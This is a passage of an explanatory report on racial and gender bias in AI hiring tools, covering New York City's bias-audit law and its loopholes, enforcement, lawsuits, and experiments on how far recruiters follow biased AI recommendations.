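The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. A company that treats a model's score as one consideration among several can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply.

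*§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, requires the auditor to calculate an acceptance rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the acceptance rate is the share of a group that scores above the median. Using the median makes tools easier to compare, but an employer who interviews only the top 5% of applicants could have a large disparity at that cutoff even if there is almost none at the median.

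The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and the city doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Auditors don't have to examine age or disability, the two characteristics on which post-trained language models did worst in the hiring studies described earlier.

An audit may also combine data from several employers, including data for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data into one calculation. An audit of pymetrics done that way could have found no adverse impact on any racial group, despite the 82 positions with adverse impact.

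Of the 14 combinations of sex and race in the same worked example, only Native American or Alaska Native women have an impact ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. They are 17 of more than 2,500 applicants, and the rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must still explain the omission and give the group's size and acceptance rate, but the table would then contain no ratio below 0.8.

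The example also excludes 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, use a simple calculation to show how much such people could matter. If all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, that group's acceptance rate would lie between two limits:

lowest = accepted ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest = (accepted + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

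In the city's example, the tool accepts 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84 compared with White applicants. If all 250 applicants of unknown race were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool accepted. They are very unlikely to all be Black, but if only 38 were, in line with the Black share of the other applicants, and the tool had rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77. The city doesn't allow auditors to fill such gaps by estimating people's race.

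### What the published audits contain

In the law's early months, few employers published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found only 13 distinct audit reports, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary. Employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers them that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or has concluded that it doesn't need one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

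Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, searched for audit reports for more than a year, starting when enforcement began in July 2023. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. The law requires a new audit every year a tool is in use, but for 25 reports from 2023 they could find only 13 follow-up reports from 2024.

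In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. These figures are hard to interpret because 83% of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. If all the applicants with missing information were assigned to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resemble the others, 28% could have been below 0.8.

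Some of the data was unrelated to real applicants. The law allows an employer with too little data of its own to use "test data", for which the city sets no standard. About 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another the test data produced equal acceptance rates for every group. An audit based on random scores provides no information about the tool, because the scores will be roughly equal across groups whatever the tool does.

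Even when an audit used real data, readers often couldn't tell which employer the data came from. Several employers that used the same vendor had posted partly identical results, perhaps because the vendor had pooled their data. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job the tool was used for, so they couldn't make the position-by-position comparison that revealed the disparities at pymetrics. They knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law.

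A review by the New York State Comptroller then found that the city had missed many apparent violations. DLA Piper reports that the review covered the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The responsible department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Applicants also had trouble reaching the department to complain, since the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the Comptroller's test calls.

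The department agreed to make most of the recommended changes. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. A November 2026 briefing from another law firm, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City*, advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but the rules would still allow an employer to pool its data and leave out small groups.

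### Lawsuits and changing rules

Two US lawsuits against vendors could affect who is responsible for automated hiring decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that the software company's screening tools discriminated against them. In 2026, HR Dive's report on the pymetrics study described the case as ongoing. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, so a ruling that vendors can be liable would matter to every company that sells such tools. The second case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, is against the company behind the résumé study. According to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026), it concerns whether scoring applicants creates a duty to inform them under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law on consumer reports. A company could violate that duty even if its scores didn't differ between groups.

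Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims, first with the 2025 executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* and then with the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on the EEOC's guidelines. Mills also reports a federal memo from that month arguing that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. This shift matters most for findings like those at pymetrics, which are entirely differences in outcomes, and less for matched-pair evidence of disparate treatment.

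States and cities can still enforce their own rules. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, July 2026) described increasingly complex requirements for employers in the state.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk by default. The resulting obligations for vendors and employers were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has reportedly postponed them to December 2027. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that their methods could help companies manage the risks of such systems in Europe, although the four-fifths threshold and the racial categories they used come from the United States.

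## From a model's decision to harm done to a person

For a gap measured in a test to harm an applicant, an employer has to use the model with a similar prompt and similar applicants. The model's answer has to affect the shortlist, and a recruiter has to accept that answer. The applicant also has to lose an opportunity they would otherwise have had.

### From 200 lost acceptances to 48

Suppose employers receive 10,000 applications from one group, and a model's acceptance rate for that group is 2 percentage points lower than for another. If the model decides alone, the group gets 200 fewer acceptances than it would with equal treatment. But suppose only 30% of the applications go through the model, and recruiters let its decision stand 80% of the time. In the other 20%, they decide for themselves and favour neither group. The loss is then

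10,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 48 acceptances

If one in 20 accepted applicants eventually gets the job, 48 lost acceptances amount to two or three lost jobs. The 48 is also a net figure, so the model might have rejected 72 people because of their group and accepted 24 others for the same reason.

Real estimates need the same inputs, and most of them are unknown. *AI in hiring*, a VoxDev article by Jiafu An's résumé-audit team, warns that such biases could affect the job opportunities of hundreds of thousands of workers. In the team's test of GPT-3.5, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely than white men to reach a cutoff of 80 out of 100. At that rate, 100,000 lost acceptances would take about 7 million applications from Black men if the model decided alone, or about 30 million with the 30% and 80% used above. That may be possible in a large labour market, but surveys of adoption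 can't confirm it. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than half of US firms use AI-based tools in recruitment, but those tools may not be language models, and firms may not use them for every vacancy.

### Repeated stages and biased recruiters

Many employers screen applicants more than once. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups go through three stages, and each stage accepts 50% of one group and 48% of the other.

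| | Favoured group | Other group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one stage | 5,000 | 4,800 | 0.96 |
| After two stages | 2,500 | 2,304 | 0.92 |
| After three stages | 1,250 | 1,106 | 0.88 |

The difference in numbers shrinks from 200 to 144, but the proportional disadvantage triples, and the people who drop out later were closer to a job. After six such stages, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the four-fifths threshold, although the ratio at each single stage is well above it.

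This assumes that the gap is the same at every stage. It could easily shrink, because if the first stage is harder for one group, its members who pass may be better qualified on average and do well later. It could also reverse, as when GPT-3.5 picked white women most often from a list and then recommended lower salaries for them.

The harm also depends on how recruiters would have decided without the model, even when the audit result is the same. In the first example, the audit finds a 2-point gap, and the model replaces the recruiter's judgement in 2,400 cases. If recruiters would have treated both groups equally, the disfavoured group loses 48 acceptances because of the model. If recruiters would have had a 3-point gap against the same group, it would have lost 72 acceptances without the model, so it gets 24 more with the model.

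With recent models, the direction of the bias may also change. If a model favours Black names by 1 point and the recruiters it replaces favour white names by 2.1 points, as employers in the large US field experiment did, Black applicants gain about 74 acceptances in those 2,400 cases. Where places are limited, other applicants lose those acceptances, and a white applicant whom the model rejects because of his name is still harmed. The comparison with recruiters shows only whether the group as a whole is better or worse off than before.

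### Recruiters who see a biased recommendation

The 80% in the example is invented, but researchers have tried to measure how far people follow biased advice. This matters for most employers, since only 21% of companies in a 2024 survey said they reject applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim et al., 2025), which cites that survey, reports a résumé-screening experiment with members of the US public on Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The analysis covered 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people.

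Each participant had four minutes to read a job description and five men's résumés and pick three men to interview. Four of the candidates had work histories of about equal quality. Two of these were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate had the wrong experience for the job, and the researchers dropped any decision that selected him, so every remaining choice included two men from one group and one from the other. The recommendations came from a simulated AI system, so the researchers could set its bias. The table gives the results for high-status jobs such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

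| Simulated AI | Recommendations that favour white men | Participants who chose a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white men | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias for the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderate bias almost exactly and largely followed severe bias, whichever group it favoured. A 90% chance of a white majority means they picked about 95% of the white men and 55% of the others. This 40-point gap is close to the 50-point maximum the format allows.

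The experiment probably overstates how far recruiters would follow a model. The candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to disagree with the recommendation, and nobody got or lost a job. The biases were also very large. Even the moderate ones, which Wilson and colleagues took from embedding models like those in the 2024 study behind the 85% figure, are far bigger than the gaps of a point or so that recent chat models show when they assess one applicant at a time. But a recruiter is even less likely to notice and correct a gap that small.

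Taking an implicit association test before choosing seemed to make participants' choices less stereotyped. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with words or pictures, here ones related to social status. Participants who took it first showed a preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs that was about 13 points higher. The overall pattern was significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The pattern was also not specific to biased recommendations, so the test may have changed people's choices in general without making them more resistant to the AI.

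Distrusting the system gave participants limited protection from its bias. When severe bias favoured the non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 points less likely to choose a majority of white candidates than without AI. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, choices moved by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran in the opposite direction.

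Professionals followed advice much less in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well, and the person hired received a wage of about €4.

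Some of the professionals got advice from a random forest, a statistical model much simpler than a language model. One version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the other ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told the professionals which version they had and warned those with the first version that it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Choosing at random would match the advice half the time, so 55% is equivalent to following it in one case in ten and choosing at random in the rest. This weak influence still changed who lost out. The professionals favoured women when they had no advice, but with the biased system they favoured men and also turned against Italian applicants. The system that ignored gender removed the gender gap,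 but the professionals were no more likely to follow it than to follow the biased one.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason for the contrast. Gaudeul and colleagues used professionals, real money, an explicit warning and applicants who differed from one another. The contrast still matters for the invented example, where 30% of applications go through the model. A 2-point gap there means 60 fewer acceptances if recruiters always follow the model and 6 fewer if they follow it one time in ten.

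Neither result supports relying on a recruiter to catch the bias. In its summary of the European experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review, mentions two studies in which applicants felt better about an organisation when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection.

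### Field experiments with real applicants

In the largest recent field experiment, using AI to interview applicants changed who got a job, even though people made the final decision. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company to randomly assign more than 67,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and they were no less productive.

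This confirms that a model's work at one stage can affect who gets hired. But the AI asked questions and did not accept or reject anyone, so the 12% doesn't measure gaps between groups. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that applicants reported half as much gender discrimination after an AI interview as after a human one. That is encouraging, but it reflects how applicants felt about the interviews and can't replace a comparison of men's and women's offers.

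*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI's report changes a recruiter's shortlist. Two of the four researchers have positions at micro1, the company whose interview system they tested. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview, but only some of the recruiters saw the resulting report. Those recruiters chose people with weaker résumé scores and stronger skills in the interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had picked whom passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. After adjusting for position, the difference was 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be much smaller.

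The second experiment made the AI interview a step in a normal application, and about three-quarters of the 25,536 people invited didn't complete it. Recruiters could still have shortlisted those 19,133 people but did not consider them. Women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. That gap is as large as many found in audits of recent models, and it arose before the model had evaluated anyone. Applicants also spent about 53 hours in interviews for every hour that recruiters saved.

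Avery and colleagues found a larger effect of this kind. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Of the applicants asked only to confirm interest, 85% continued, compared with 40% of those asked to record an interview with no interviewer present. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, similarly suggest that language models may have their largest effect on hiring before any screening, by changing who applies.

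Avery and colleagues then had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 interviews. The tool uses an older kind of language model to read the transcripts. The table compares the top quarter by each set of scores with everyone who completed an interview. Underrepresented minorities here are mostly Black and Hispanic applicants.

| | All interviewed | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter |
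|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% |

The published difference is larger for the top tenth, but that comparison is unequal because so many applicants tied on the recruiters' scores that the recruiters' top tenth and top quarter contain the same people.

The recruiters' shortlist is closer than the AI's to the mix of people interviewed, so the difference between the shortlists does not show that the recruiters were biased and the AI corrected this. Better evidence for the AI is that its scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' success in the labour market a year later, according to their LinkedIn profiles. That success partly reflects other employers' decisions, which may be biased. The shortlists were hypothetical, so no applicant gained or lost a job because of either set of scores.

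The recorded interview and the AI's scoring had opposite effects for women. An audit of the scoring alone would have missed the women who never recorded an interview. *AI Integration in Hiring*, a randomised trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, may provide more evidence on complete hiring processes. It is scheduled to run until the end of May 2027, and the plan includes measuring performance after hiring.

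### Whether artificial tests predict realistic behaviour

None of these experiments tested whether a model with a large gap in an audit also has a large gap when people use it. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, studied a version of this question for gender stereotypes about occupations. They compared "trick tests", short artificial prompts designed to bring out bias, with tasks that people might give a model.

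One trick test used a sentence in which a physician hired a secretary because "she" was overwhelmed with clients, and the model had to identify who "she" was. A biased model does worse on this sentence than on the same one with "he". The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. The researchers applied the same three measures of bias to both kinds of task, in seven models from two families.

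The results from the trick tests did not help in choosing a model. Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three trick tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also varied among the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories did little to predict a good result for the language exercises.

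Nine comparisons among three old models can't rule out a moderate relationship, and writing a stereotyped story is not the same as making a decision about a person. But later work points the same way. Guey and colleagues ran bias tests on ten models in 2026 and found that different tests identified different models as the most biased. Cyberey and colleagues found that average gaps did not reliably predict who lost out when places were limited.

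A direct test for hiring would measure each model's gap twice across a range of models, first with a standard audit and then with employers' own prompts and applicants. Karvonen and Marks did part of this when they added company details to their prompts. Gaps then appeared, which shows that a simple test can give false reassurance.

### What a life-saving dilemma stands for

Dilemmas about whom to save are harder to match to a real decision than hiring prompts, which resemble something employers do. Engineers have no reason to let a chatbot choose whom a self-driving car hits, and the car would have no data on the pedestrians' religion. The closest real decisions are probably emergency triage, organ allocation and the distribution of aid, where there isn't enough for everyone. But people who make those decisions have information about medical need, chances of survival or income, which most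 of the dilemmas leave out. The more the people in need differ in these respects, the less often a preference between groups can decide the outcome.

None of the dilemma studies described earlier also examined the same models' decisions about patients or aid payments. The closest evidence comes from separate simulations, and it doesn't suggest that a model's dilemma answers are closely connected to such decisions. Several models in the exchange-rate test strongly favoured non-white people, but models showed no significant racial preference in Vohra and Ravikiran's triage test, and Lukk's rankings of aid requests gave no minority group a significant advantage.

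These studies didn't all use the same models or cues, so they can't settle the question. A better study would give the same models both the dilemmas and a set of realistic patient or aid files, then check whether the models with the strongest preferences in the dilemmas also have the largest gaps between groups in the files. It would need many models, because with only 14 the correlation would have to be above about 0.53 to be significant. Until there is such evidence, dilemmas can show that a model distinguishes between groups, but they are a poor basis for predicting how it would treat a patient.

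### An early warning or evidence of harm

One reason to act on gaps found in tests is that an audit can find a problem before an employer uses the model, while hiring records only exist after people have lost out. Rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, so complaints are an unreliable way to detect bias. One model may also serve many employers, so a small preference could affect many people. If recruiters behave at all like the participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues, they will pass most of the bias on.

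The opposing argument is that too many steps lie between a test result and harm to an applicant. The gaps in recent models are mostly small and change with the prompt, and some reverse when the format changes. An employer who corrects for a gap in one test could create a gap in real use, or overcorrect, as the instruction to favour women did in the PNAS study. Replacing a model because of its test result could also leave applicants with recruiters who discriminate more.

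How strong the evidence must be depends on how it will be used. Repeating an audit with the employer's own prompt and past applications takes little effort, so even weak evidence justifies it. Replacing a model is harder to justify until that second audit finds the same gap. A claim that a certain number of people lost jobs because of a model requires a figure for every step from the model's decision to the lost job, and an audit alone cannot supply them all.

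Waiting for direct proof of harm also has a drawback, because only very large employers have enough applicants to produce it. An employer could randomly send some applications through the model and the rest straight to recruiters, then compare the gap in acceptance rates between groups under each method. With acceptance rates near 50%, detecting a 2-point change in the gap would take nearly 80,000 applications, while about 1,000 matched pairs can be enough to detect a 2-point gap in the model's own decisions.
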